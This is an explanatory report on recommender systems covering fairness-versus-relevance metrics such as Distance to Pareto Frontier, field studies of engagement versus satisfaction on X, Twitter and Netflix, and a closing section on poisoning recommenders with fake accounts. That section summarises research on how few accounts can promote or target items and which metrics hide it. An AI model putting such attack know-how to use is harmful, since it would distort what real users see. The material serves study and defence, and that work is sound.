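| A, the fairest | 0.55 | 0.582 |
| B, the most relevant | 0.425 | 0.578 |
| C, in between | 0.50 | 0.376 |

A has the best average because its high fairness score offsets its poor relevance. The average weights the two equally, although a point of fairness may be much easier to gain than a point of relevance. A is furthest from the evaluator's target balance, and C is closest.

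Averages also depend on which scores go into them, because the various relevance and fairness scores have different ranges, as Rampisela found. In the Last.fm data of Rampisela and colleagues, re-ranking the lists of one model, ItemKNN, to spread exposure had these effects:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| NDCG | 0.245 | 0.119 |
| Jain index | 0.042 | 0.094 |
| Entropy | 0.589 | 0.735 |
| Average of NDCG and Jain index | 0.144 | 0.107 |
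| Average of NDCG and entropy | 0.417 | 0.427 |

Re-ranking made the recommender worse by one average and slightly better by the other, even though both averages were computed on the same lists.

When relevance and fairness scores are averaged, the score that varies more between models tends to determine the ranking. Rampisela and colleagues give an example of three models with relevance scores of 0.94, 0.93 and 0.92 and fairness scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The averages are 0.52, 0.565 and 0.61, so the models rank in the same order as they do on fairness alone. That may be the right order, since the fairest model loses only 0.02 in relevance. But it results from the wider range of the fairness scores, without anyone judging whether the gain in fairness is worth the loss in relevance.

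### Distance to Pareto Frontier, step by step

Rampisela and colleagues propose an alternative, Distance to Pareto Frontier. It compares each model with the best combinations of relevance and item fairness that the test data allow.

The method builds the frontier from an ideal recommender that has access to the items each user chose in the hidden part of the log. It fills each user's list with those items where possible and uses the least-shown items for any remaining places. It then makes the lists fairer one swap at a time, replacing an appearance of the most-recommended item with an item that nobody has been shown or, if there is none, with the least-recommended item. It makes each swap where this reduces relevance least.

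After every swap, the method computes both scores. It stops when no item appears more often than an equal split requires. If ten users each get two recommendations from a set of four items, that limit is 20 ÷ 4 = 5 appearances per item. The frontier consists of the pairs of scores that no other pair beats.

**Choosing the weight.** The evaluator picks a weight α between 0 and 1, which sets the target's position along the frontier. A weight of 0 puts it at the most relevant end, 1 at the fairest end and 0.5 halfway along the curve. Suppose the frontier has four points, with relevance first and fairness second:

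(1.0, 0.4), (0.9, 0.7), (0.6, 0.9), (0.4, 1.0)

The distances between neighbouring points are 0.32, 0.36 and 0.22, so the frontier is 0.90 long and its midpoint is at 0.45. The second point, at 0.32, is closer to the midpoint than the third, at 0.68, so the target is the second point, (0.9, 0.7).

**Measuring the distance.** The last step is to calculate the straight-line distance from each model to the target:

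distance = √[(target relevance − model relevance)² + (target fairness − model fairness)²]

A model with scores of (0.3, 0.5) has a distance of √(0.60² + 0.20²) = 0.63. One with scores of (0.2, 0.65) has a distance of 0.70. The first model is therefore better by this method, although its average score is lower (0.40 versus 0.425).

The two methods disagree here because squaring makes large shortfalls count for more. Without squaring, the first model's shortfalls would add up to 0.80 and the second's to 0.75, so the second model would win. The first model is 0.60 short of the target on relevance and 0.20 short on fairness, so a small gain in relevance reduces its distance three times as much as an equal gain in fairness. A weight of 0.5 therefore puts the target halfway along the frontier without making the two scores matter equally.

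Rampisela and colleagues also tested a version that adds the two shortfalls without squaring them, and it ranked the models exactly as a simple average did. This follows from the arithmetic as long as the target beats every model on both scores. Much of the method's disagreement with averaging therefore comes from using straight-line distance. That distance also doesn't entirely solve the problem of scale, because stretching the fairness axis could change which model is closest to the target.

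### Experiments on six datasets

Rampisela and colleagues tested the method with four recommenders. They ran each one without re-ranking and with each of three fairness re-rankers, then compared the resulting 16 versions on six datasets of music, beauty products, videos, jokes and films. On each dataset, the version with the most relevant recommendations was not the fairest.

They first checked whether the swapping procedure finds the true frontier. Real data has too many combinations to search fully, with about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 items out of 100 for a single user. So they drew 100 tiny samples from each dataset, each with two to five users and four or five items, and tried every combination. The procedure found the exact frontier in at least 93% of the samples from every dataset, and the errors in the rest were mostly small. This is good evidence for tiny catalogues, but errors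 could be larger in big ones.

The researchers then compared the method with averaging, using 12 pairs of relevance and fairness scores. The two methods gave different best versions in 29% of cases. This rate ranged from 0% on the beauty products data to 58% on Last.fm. It was higher with scores that depend on list order, such as NDCG (44%), than with precision and recall (14%). In a further test, using artificial recommendations whose relevance ranged from the best possible to zero, the methods gave different results 74% of the time.

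These figures show that the choice of method matters, but not that selecting by distance gives the better recommender. The experiments had no independent standard for testing that, such as the opinions of users or creators. The version with the shortest distance was never the most relevant one, and it differed from the fairest one half the time. The researchers regard this as a sign of balance, which they designed the method to achieve.

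On the video and joke datasets, the frontier was short. For most pairs of scores, some recommendations came close to both maximum relevance and maximum fairness, so changing the weight hardly affected the ranking of the models. The researchers conclude that fairness doesn't necessarily require sacrificing relevance. However, the ideal recommender knew the users' choices in advance, and the random split of these datasets spread the choices in the hidden part over 64–100% of all items. A real recommender can face a steep trade-off even when the ideal one faces almost none.

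The video data contain examples of both situations. One re-ranker improved both accuracy and fairness for ItemKNN, raising NDCG from 0.009 to 0.011 and cutting the Gini index of exposure from 0.47 to 0.24. This moved ItemKNN towards the frontier, though its accuracy was very low to begin with. Applied to NCL, the most accurate model, the same re-ranker cut the Gini index from 0.97 to 0.91 but reduced NDCG by a third, from 0.038 to 0.025.

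Computing the full frontier took between under a minute and 76 minutes on five of the datasets, and about 14 hours on the jokes dataset, which had the most users in the test data. Using only six points on the frontier produced almost the same ranking of models, with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.90. Evaluators who find α too abstract can instead set a minimum relevance and use the fairest frontier point that meets it as the target.

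The method has so far covered only fairness to individual items, and only offline. Its scores don't measure clicks, survey answers or retention. Extending it to those would be difficult, because working out the ideal recommender would require knowing how users would react to items they never saw.

### The slope depends on the algorithm and the domain

Offline studies also show that a trade-off found with one recommender may not exist with another. Moscati, Deldjoo and colleagues (2023), in *Multiobjective Hyperparameter Optimization of Recommender Systems*, trained four algorithms on music, film and grocery data with many different settings. They kept the settings that no other setting beat across five metrics: accuracy (NDCG), coverage, novelty, item fairness and user fairness. For each algorithm and dataset, they fitted a straight line between NDCG and each of the other metrics. A negative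 slope means the other metric tends to get worse as accuracy rises.

In 8 of the 12 combinations of algorithm and domain, at least one of the four slopes was negative. This is weaker evidence of a general trade-off than it sounds, because if a coin toss decided the sign of each slope, about 11 of the 12 combinations would have at least one negative slope. Of all 48 slopes, 22 were negative: 8 of the 12 for novelty, 6 for coverage, 5 for item fairness and 3 for user fairness.

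The slopes for item fairness, which here means showing popular and unpopular items in proportion to their past use, varied widely:

| Algorithm | Music (Last.fm) | Films (MovieLens) | Groceries (Amazon Pantry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPR | +1.00 | −0.15 | +0.11 |
| ItemKNN | −1.58 | +0.61 | −3.12 |
| LightGCN | +7.69 | +0.24 | +10.37 |
| MultVAE | −0.86 | −0.34 | +0.11 |

Moscati and colleagues rescaled the metrics within each domain, so a slope of −0.34 means that fairness falls by 34% of its range as accuracy rises across its full range. Only LightGCN's slope has the same sign in all three domains, but its music result deserves little trust because the algorithm barely worked there. Its average NDCG for music was 0.007, compared with at least 0.156 for the other algorithms.

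Positive slopes are possible on this frontier because a setting could qualify on any of the five metrics, so accuracy and fairness could rise together while novelty fell. With only two metrics, the frontier would have to slope downwards, since otherwise one point would beat another on both. Positive slopes can also appear because the researchers chose the settings on one part of the data and measured them on another. The slopes therefore describe what happens when engineers tune a particular algorithm, and a platform has to measure its own trade-off with its own algorithm and data.

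A single slope also doesn't show which algorithm offers the best choices. In *Unveiling the Potential of Recommender Systems through Multi-Objective Metrics*, Paparella, Di Palma and colleagues (2024) compared whole frontiers by their hypervolume. For two metrics, this is the area of the chart containing every pair of scores that some point on the frontier matches or exceeds on both metrics. Measured from the corner where both scores are zero, a frontier with the points (0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4) covers an area of 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.10.

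In one study, researchers trained five algorithms with 32 settings each on three datasets. On MovieLens, EASE was among the most accurate, but its hypervolume for accuracy and popularity bias was only 0.003, compared with 0.140 for RP3β. EASE had 21 settings on its own frontier and RP3β had 15, but the EASE settings all gave similar results, so tuning it could hardly reduce popularity bias. For LightGCN on Amazon music data, one setting was best on both metrics, so there was no trade-off within that algorithm.

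A weakness of hypervolume is that it counts the whole frontier, including combinations the platform would never release. An algorithm may score highest on Paparella and colleagues' measure only because some of its settings are very fair and very inaccurate, so a platform with a minimum standard for accuracy should exclude settings that fall below it before comparing the areas.

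## What live platforms have found

Offline tests can't show how people react when their feed changes, and evidence from live services is mixed. On social networks, engagement often conflicts with what users say they want, especially for political posts. At Netflix, engagement rose while viewing spread across more titles.

### Political tweets that users didn't want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) compared two Twitter (now X) feeds for each of 806 American users in February 2023. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts that user followed. Users then judged all of these tweets in a random order that mixed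 the two feeds, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Overall, users liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD), but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's A/B tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the service. So engagement conflicted with stated preferences for political tweets, but not for tweets as a whole. Milli and colleagues didn't measure engagement, so this comparison combines their survey with company tests on other users.

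The ranked political tweets were also angrier. About 62% of them expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility to the author's political opponents, compared with 38%. After reading the ranked tweets, users felt 0.17 SD worse about their political opponents. The researchers had expected ranked tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for retention. Readers did feel happier (by 0.12 SD), but they also felt angrier (by 0.27 SD), sadder and more anxious.

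Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of the 20 or so they had judged. It contained less anger, less hostility and fewer partisan tweets than Twitter's ranking. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the user's opponents, and almost all of the drop in hostility from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common. Ranking by stated preferences could therefore make a feed more pleasant while showing people more of what they already believe.

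A small change in how the researchers broke ties between tweets reduced this risk. Users could only answer yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied, and the researchers had ordered these at random. When they instead favoured tied tweets without hostility, the feed contained far less hostility and didn't show readers more tweets from their own side. The feed's stated-preference score didn't fall, since tied tweets have the same score.

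The third feed was an exploratory simulation, and half of its small pool consisted of tweets that Twitter had chosen for engagement. A platform could draw on thousands of posts, perhaps including polite ones from the other side. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also judged every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many.

### Values, replies and party on X

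In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They asked about users' values rather than individual posts, using a standard list of 19 values, such as tradition and caring. The researchers looked at all recent posts from the accounts each user followed, used a language model trained on human judgements to identify the values each post expressed, and then worked out which values made X more likely to promote a post into the user's "For You" feed.

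The researchers measured alignment with a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). People's values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their outlook. The correlation between people's values and those the algorithm promoted was −0.15. X tended to promote posts about tradition, security and obeying rules, and to demote posts about caring for others and protecting nature.

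The result differed by party, and also by type of engagement:

| Users' own values compared with the values in | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In a second, preregistered study, the correlation for promoted posts was −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans. The partisan gap appeared again, but the feed may be neither aligned nor misaligned for Republicans.

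Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain much of this. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. X's published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Democrats often reply to posts that offend them, the model may learn to show them more such posts, which then attract more replies.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The researchers had value labels for only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, so the last row of the table depends on roughly 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs an experimental test. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news article about the study, overstates the finding when it says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The study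 found the opposite for likes and reposts.

This is a conflict between what an engagement-based ranking promotes and what users say matters to them. The finding is weaker evidence about quality than a survey about individual posts, because someone who cares little about tradition may still want to read about a border dispute. The study also covers only posts from followed accounts, and X's ranking has changed since. It predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023 and now predicts 15.

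The team has built a browser extension that re-ranks the feed by users' stated values. According to Stanford HAI, Epstein warns that it could echo people's tastes, the same risk Milli and colleagues found.

### Low-quality news on seven platforms

Engagement and quality can conflict even without a ranking algorithm. In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) collected almost 11 million posts with links to news sites, mostly from January 2024. The posts came from X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. They scored each link by its publisher's reliability, using combined expert ratings of 11,520 sites.

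Famous accounts get more likes than obscure ones whatever they post, so the study compared each user's posts only with that user's other posts. Links to the least reliable sites, such as conspiracy sites, got about 7% more likes and reshares than the same user's links to the most reliable ones, such as Reuters. Lower-quality links got more likes and reshares on all seven platforms, including the left-leaning ones.

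Engagement and source quality therefore conflicted for the average post, but reliable news still received far more engagement in total because people shared much more of it.

Mastodon shows posts in chronological order, and the link between low quality and engagement was particularly strong there. Mosleh and colleagues conclude that users' preferences may be responsible, for example a taste for novel, negative or moralizing stories. The difference in engagement came more from weak engagement with well-known outlets, such as the *New York Times* and Reuters, than from unusually high engagement with unreliable sites. Paywalls didn't explain the difference. Perhaps people had already seen the big outlets' stories elsewhere, but the study didn't test this.

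An algorithm can still strengthen or weaken the effect. X was the only platform with view counts, and low-quality links got more views there too. But low quality was only a fifth as strongly associated with views as with engagement. X's ranking may have limited the reach of such links, or the people who reshare them may have few followers.

The study is observational, and a user may write a more provocative post when linking to a tabloid than to the BBC. Users who share only one kind of source have little influence on the result. The researchers also couldn't include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, where many people get their news.

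### Moving hostile posts down the feed

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on X that increased or reduced the number of hostile political posts in people's feeds. The researchers ran it in the summer of 2024 without the company's help, and 1,256 Americans completed it. A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed and sent it to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile.

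After three days without changes, the extension altered the feeds for a week. In one experiment, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which reduced exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it inserted extra hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds kept their original order.

Participants' feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100 when they saw fewer hostile posts, and cooled by 2.5 degrees when they saw more. The researchers estimate that polarization in the United States takes about three years to change by that much. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, although a survey after the experiment found no lasting effect on their emotions.

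The effects on engagement were less certain:

| | Control | Fewer hostile posts | Control | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions per day | 1.53 | 1.49 | 1.65 | 1.53 |
| Share of posts liked | 4.96% | 4.15% | 4.48% | 5.46% |
| Share of posts reshared | 0.74% | 0.46% | 0.52% | 1.07% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and Piccardi and colleagues infer that any effect would be small. The results don't support that inference very well. In the group with fewer hostile posts, the share of posts liked was 16% lower than in the control group, and the share reshared was 38% lower. Drops of that size would matter a great deal to a platform, but the experiment was too small to distinguish them from chance.

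The journal *Science* later published a version of the study that did find a trade-off, though apparently a mild one, between reducing hostile posts and keeping engagement up. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, participants who saw fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones, which may explain why the effect was mild. A platform might therefore lose little engagement by replacing hostile political posts with moderate ones, but more by removing political posts altogether.

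The experiment lasted a week, which is too short to measure retention. The participants were all Democrats or Republicans with some politics in their feeds, and they used X on a computer during an election campaign. The experiment changed only what participants saw, but if X moved hostile posts down for everyone, people might also write fewer of them.

### Netflix's 60-day holdback

At Netflix, engagement and item-side fairness improved together. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* reports on a cumulative holdback with 8,559,252 subscribers that ran for 60 days from February to April 2025. The updates withheld from the holdback group included new model designs, new input data, separate rankers for particular screens, and different weights for plays, viewing time and thumbs. None targeted titles by popularity.

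| Measure | Effect of the updates |
|---|---|
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played per user | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Plays per visit | +0.47% |
| Concentration of recommendations (Herfindahl-Hirschman index) | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays (Herfindahl-Hirschman index) | −1.2% |

These gains are small, but they came from only two months of work on a mature system. Netflix researchers have estimated that going back to the main algorithm of ten years ago would cut the number of days with a play by 4%. The updates gained about a twentieth of that. The weekly results were stable or growing, so the effect was not just due to novelty.

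Recommendations and plays moved away from the most popular 5% of titles and towards the next 45%, while the least popular half gained almost nothing. The paper attributes this to popularity bias. A better model can match moderately popular titles to the right viewers with less evidence about who would enjoy them, but the most obscure titles still have too few viewers to learn from. The makers of those titles would see little improvement in fairness.

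Plays became less concentrated, but by much less than recommendations did. Viewers can still search for a hit that no longer appears on their home page, or continue one they have already started.

Netflix had tested each update separately before releasing it, and presumably dropped those that hurt engagement. The holdback therefore shows that the updates a company chooses to release can raise engagement and make exposure more equal at the same time, but not how often the two goals conflict among all the updates its engineers try.

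### Why a smaller share of titles got a thumbs-up

Netflix judged quality by whether people kept watching a title and whether they gave it a thumbs-up. A title counted as completed if someone watched it for a set time on the first day, or to the end if it was shorter. Users completed 1.3% more titles, whether the set time was 15, 30 or 45 minutes. They also gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings.

Among titles for which Netflix asked for a rating, the share with a thumbs-up fell slightly. The share of titles that people watched for at least 30 minutes also fell slightly. The shares watched for at least 15 and at least 45 minutes did not change measurably, and neither did the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down ratings.

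The researchers' explanation is that better recommendations led people to watch extra titles that they liked less than their usual choices. For example, someone who used to watch ten titles and like five might, after the updates, also try an eleventh and find it passable. The share they like would fall from 50% to about 45%, although they still enjoy the same five. In both groups, the more titles people had already played, the less they liked the next one, which fits this explanation.

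But the updates could also have made some of the first ten choices slightly worse. To separate the two explanations, the researchers calculated Lee bounds, which give the best and worst case for the plays that would have happened anyway. An example with invented numbers shows how the method works:

1. In the group without updates, 80% of users play a tenth title. With updates, 81% do. The method assumes that the updates only ever add plays, so about 1 in 81 of the tenth plays in the updated group is extra. That is 1.2%.
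2. Nobody knows which plays those are. Suppose 50% of tenth plays in the updated group get a thumbs-up. If all the extra plays were liked, removing them lowers the share to 49.4%. If none were liked, removing them raises it to 50.6%.
3. In the group without updates, the share is 50.2%. The effect of the updates on plays that would have happened anyway is therefore between −0.8 and +0.4 percentage points.

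This range includes zero, so the updates could have made those plays better or worse. Netflix's real bounds also did not consistently show whether the titles people switched to were better or worse. The researchers conclude that the average title was of "comparable quality", but the data are also consistent with a small decline.

All six authors worked at Netflix during the project. That gave them data that outsiders can't get, but nobody outside the company can repeat the test, and Netflix has an interest in showing that its recommendations help both viewers and less popular titles. The admission that some averages fell makes the paper more credible. Its main results don't include cancellations or survey answers, so they can't show whether subscribers thought the extra viewing was worth their time.

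### Spotify's earlier experiment

In 2020, Holtz and colleagues published a field experiment at Spotify on the connection between engagement and diversity. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* cites it as evidence that personalized recommendations can raise engagement and spread total consumption over more products. However, Spotify's experiment compared personalized recommendations with non-personalized ones, while Netflix compared an older personalized system with a newer one.

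Recommendations can become more varied across all users while becoming less varied for each one. Suppose a music service recommends the same mix of ten podcasts to everyone, then switches to recommending ten about football to one listener and ten about cooking to another. The service now promotes 20 podcasts instead of ten, but each listener gets recommendations on only one subject. Netflix's result is somewhat reassuring, since the number of different titles per user rose by more than the number of plays. But a viewer who watches more titles may still be watching more of the same genre.

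### Chronological feeds

A chronological feed is a useful comparison because it ignores predicted engagement. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American X users to the chronological or the algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The study was completed by 4,965 users. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

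Among people who had been using X's chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 SD. About 82% of those who switched used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. For people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off lowered engagement by 0.06 SD, which was not statistically significant. Neither switch measurably changed life satisfaction, so there was no sign that the extra use made people happier or less happy. But life satisfaction is a blunt measure of X's effects, because it depends mostly on other things.

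The algorithm changed the content of the feed much more:

| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |
| Posts from news organizations | 27% | 11% |
| Posts from political activists | 22% | 27% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42% | 52% |

Raters who care about reliable information might rate the algorithmic feed lower, although news organizations vary in reliability. Users who come to X for fun might prefer that feed.

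Switching the algorithm on also made people's views on policy and current events more conservative, by 0.12 SD, but switching it off didn't reverse the change. Gauthier and colleagues found that people had started following conservative activists the algorithm showed them. Users keep these follows when they switch the algorithm off, so their chronological feed still reflects its earlier recommendations. This makes chronological feeds an imperfect baseline, including in the study by Milli and colleagues. The people who had the algorithm switched on and those who had it switched off had also chosen different feeds before the experiment, so personality differences may explain part of the difference in effects.

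The main comparison on other platforms comes from experiments Meta ran with academics during the 2020 US election. According to Gauthier and colleagues' summary, replacing the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones lowered engagement and substantially changed the political content people saw, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues add that changing how much people saw from politically like-minded sources had no detectable effect on these outcomes either. Milli and colleagues point out that such experiments can't capture how ranking changes what people post.

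In September 2026, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told journalists in Australia that engagement can fall by as much as 50% when users switch to a chronological feed, and that satisfaction drops sharply. If he is right, ranking improves both engagement and satisfaction. But he made the claim while Australia was consulting on a law that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off, and outsiders can't check from a press briefing how Instagram measured satisfaction or whether it assigned users at random. On Twitter, users preferred ranked tweets to chronological ones by only 0.06 standard deviations.

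Mosseri's explanation was that companies, brands and publishers fill a chronological feed. Constantin (2026), in *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, agrees that this is a problem but argues that Instagram created it, because its ranked feed rewarded professional accounts for posting so much. A chronological feed with a limit on posts per account might do better than the one Instagram offers.

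### Why the results differ

The type of content clearly matters. The best evidence is from Milli and colleagues, because the same people answered the same question about the same feeds, and they preferred the ranked tweets overall but not the political ones. People often respond to political posts they dislike, so a ranking that rewards replies also rewards angry ones. Few people watch a film for an hour in order to criticize it, so a long play on Netflix is better evidence of liking than a reply to a tweet. Engagement can still be a poor sign of liking for entertainment, as YouTube found with misleading thumbnails.

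The choice of metrics also makes agreement more or less likely. Netflix trains its recommender on plays, viewing time and thumbs, and judged quality by the last two, so a large fall in either would have been surprising. The studies of X surveyed users about which posts they wanted, their values and their feelings towards opponents, and these answers can change independently of likes and replies. If Netflix asked viewers the next morning whether they were glad they had watched, it might find more conflict.

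The comparisons also differed. Netflix replaced a model with a better one that had the same aim, which can push the Pareto frontier outwards. Most of the social media studies compared ranking by engagement with ranking by something else, or changed the order to favour another goal, which is more likely to reduce engagement. Both results could occur on the same platform. X could improve engagement and satisfaction with a more accurate model, and Netflix could face a trade-off if it changed its ranking weights.

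Sample size affects which conflicts a study can detect. With millions of subscribers, Netflix could measure a change of 0.21% in the number of days with a play. Piccardi and colleagues had 727 people in their main comparison and couldn't establish whether a 16% difference in likes was real.

Most of the favorable results come from companies, and most of the unfavorable ones from independent researchers. Companies decide which of their thousands of tests to publish, and academics tend to study the harms they suspect. Outsiders can survey users through a browser extension, but they usually can't follow retention for months. Companies can measure both, so a long holdback experiment that tracked survey answers separately for political and other posts would most directly show how much of the difference is due to content.

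## How fake users and fake clicks shift the metrics

The live results so far depend on the assumption that clicks come from people, but bots now produce more than half of web traffic, according to Fortune (2026). The security firm HUMAN Security reports that traffic from AI agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year. Most bots don't act on recommendations. Those that do can distort a platform's metrics in two ways: their clicks can enter the training data and change what real users see, and they can be counted in the metric itself and change what the platform's operators conclude about its users.

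### How fake profiles reach real users' lists

Matrix factorization, a common recommendation method, gives each user and each item a vector (a short list of numbers) and multiplies a user's vector by an item's to predict how much that user will like that item. Shams and Leith (2023), in *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, worked out which vectors change when fake accounts give one item high ratings. Real users' vectors stayed the same when the item vectors were held fixed, because each then depends only on that user's own ratings. But the fake ratings did move the promoted item's vector when the user vectors were held fixed, and this changes the prediction for every real user.

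Fake ratings have the most effect on items with few real ratings. In the simplest version of the model, where every user has the same one-number vector, an item's number is its average rating. Suppose five fake accounts give an item five stars. If the item had ten real ratings averaging 3, its average rises to (30 + 25) ÷ 15 = 3.67. If it had 1,000 such ratings, the average rises only to 3.01. In the full model, Shams and Leith found that the effect depends mainly on how many ratings the item has from the group of users the attacker wants to reach, so a film that is popular with teenagers can still be easy to promote to pensioners if few pensioners have rated it.

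Recommenders trained on clicks treat two items as alike if the same accounts click on both, and two users as alike if they click on the same items. Fake accounts can therefore link items that real users never connected. The model learns this link the next time it is retrained and applies it to everyone.

An attack on one group can also affect others. Suppose one group of users has the vector (1, −1) and another group with opposite tastes has (−1, 1). An item with the vector (0, 1) scores −1 with the first group and +1 with the second. If fake ratings move the item to (1, 0), the scores swap, so the system recommends the item to people who dislike it and stops recommending it to people who like it.

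### Which metrics each aim should move

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, distinguish attacks that degrade a whole system, often on behalf of a rival platform, from attacks that promote or demote particular items, usually on behalf of sellers. Wang and Ge add the aim of widening the gap in quality between groups of users, which could damage a platform's reputation or get it into legal trouble. Each aim should leave different traces:

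| Aim | Should move | May barely move |
|---|---|---|
| Promote an item | The item's exposure rises. Its CTR among real users probably falls, because it reaches people who don't want it | Overall CTR, NDCG, survey answers and the user gap |
| Demote an item | The item's exposure falls | All overall metrics. The item's own CTR may even rise if only its keenest audience still sees it |
| Degrade the whole system | NDCG, real users' CTR and survey answers fall, and later retention | The user gap, if all groups lose equally |
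| Widen a group gap | The user gap, and accuracy in at least one group | Overall accuracy, coverage and the Gini index of item exposure |

Fake accounts can successfully promote an item while barely changing overall metrics. Suppose a service shows 20 items to each of 10 million users, and fake accounts push one item into the lists of 1% of them. The item reaches 100,000 people but takes up only 0.05% of impressions. Even if nobody clicks on it, overall CTR falls only from 5.0% to 4.9975%.

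*SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how fake users affect recommendations of films, news and clothing. The researchers added fake accounts equal to 1% of real users, using six methods to promote five items. On average, NDCG stayed at 98–99% of its original value and the hit rate at 96–100%.

Fake accounts can make item-side fairness seem to improve. In the earlier example of four items shown 10, 6, 3 and 1 times, the Gini index was 0.375. If fake accounts raise the last item to 5 impressions and the others fall to 8, 5 and 2, the index drops to 0.225. The same drop could occur because a better model recommends a neglected item more often, so the index alone can't be used to tell manipulation from a real improvement.

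Fake users can demote an item by viewing it without clicking. *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (2020) describes this tactic alongside click farms. An item that gets 50 clicks from 1,000 real impressions has a CTR of 5%. Adding 250 fake impressions without clicks lowers it to 4%, and a ranker that does not correct for the fake impressions will show the item less.

### Promotion with a handful of accounts

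*Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and Liu, 2020) reports that, in tests on data from the review site Yelp, adding fake accounts equal to 0.5% of users put a random item in the recommendation lists of 150 times as many people. The item's actual reach depends on the baseline. If it was originally recommended to one user in 100,000, 150 times as many is still only 0.15% of users.

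Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, needed far fewer accounts. Their method exploits the links that a model learns between items, tying the promoted item to another that is easier to recommend. On a service with a million users, an attack at their lowest rate, 0.05%, would take 500 accounts instead of the 10,000 needed at the 1% that earlier attacks typically required. The table shows how many target users got the promoted item in their top 20, with a matrix factorization model:

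| Data | Fake accounts | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 10 (0.1%) | 0% | 1.14% |
| Amazon books | 5 (0.05%) | 0% | 0.38% |
| MovieLens films | 3 (0.1%) | 5.36% | 6.51% |
| MovieLens films | 1 (0.05%) | 5.82% | 6.20% |

The film result for a single fake account is probably noise. The two figures without an attack should be the same, but they differ by 0.47 points, which is more than the 0.38 points the single account supposedly added. The results for books are more convincing because the item started from zero, though they involve few people. The percentages are multiples of about 0.095%, which suggests roughly 1,050 target users, so 1.14% would be 12 people.

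The method's advantage over an older one also varied between tests. With randomly chosen target users on the book data, the older method reached nobody in one test. In a later test, which Mao and colleagues repeated to estimate the noise, it reached 0.31% of target users, compared with 0.74% for the new method. Mao and colleagues caution that public datasets leave out the obstacles on a real platform, such as limits on registering accounts and checks for bots. Their results make promotion at very low rates plausible but don't show that it would work on a large service.

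### Promoting an item to one subgroup

A seller of health supplements who attacks a recommender may want to reach only older users. Targeting one group also makes the attack harder to notice, because most people's recommendations stay the same. Yan, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Spattack*, tested such attacks on federated recommenders, which train on users' own devices and send only model updates to the company. They defined the target group as the users who had interacted with a chosen set of items.

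When an attacker controlled 0.1% of devices on MovieLens, the promoted item reached the top five for every user in the target group and for 3.8% of other users. Overall accuracy didn't fall, as the hit rate for lists of ten was 7.83% without the attack and 7.85% with it. PipAttack, an older attack, put the item in the top five for everyone in both groups, and the hit rate fell to 7.15%. A crude promotion attack can therefore look like an attempt to degrade the whole system, while a careful one may show up only when exposure is measured by group.

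The 0.1% in this study isn't comparable with Mao and colleagues' 0.1%. A malicious device in a federated system can send the company any model update, whereas a fake account on an ordinary platform can only click, rate and buy. Reaching a whole subgroup on an ordinary platform might take many more accounts.

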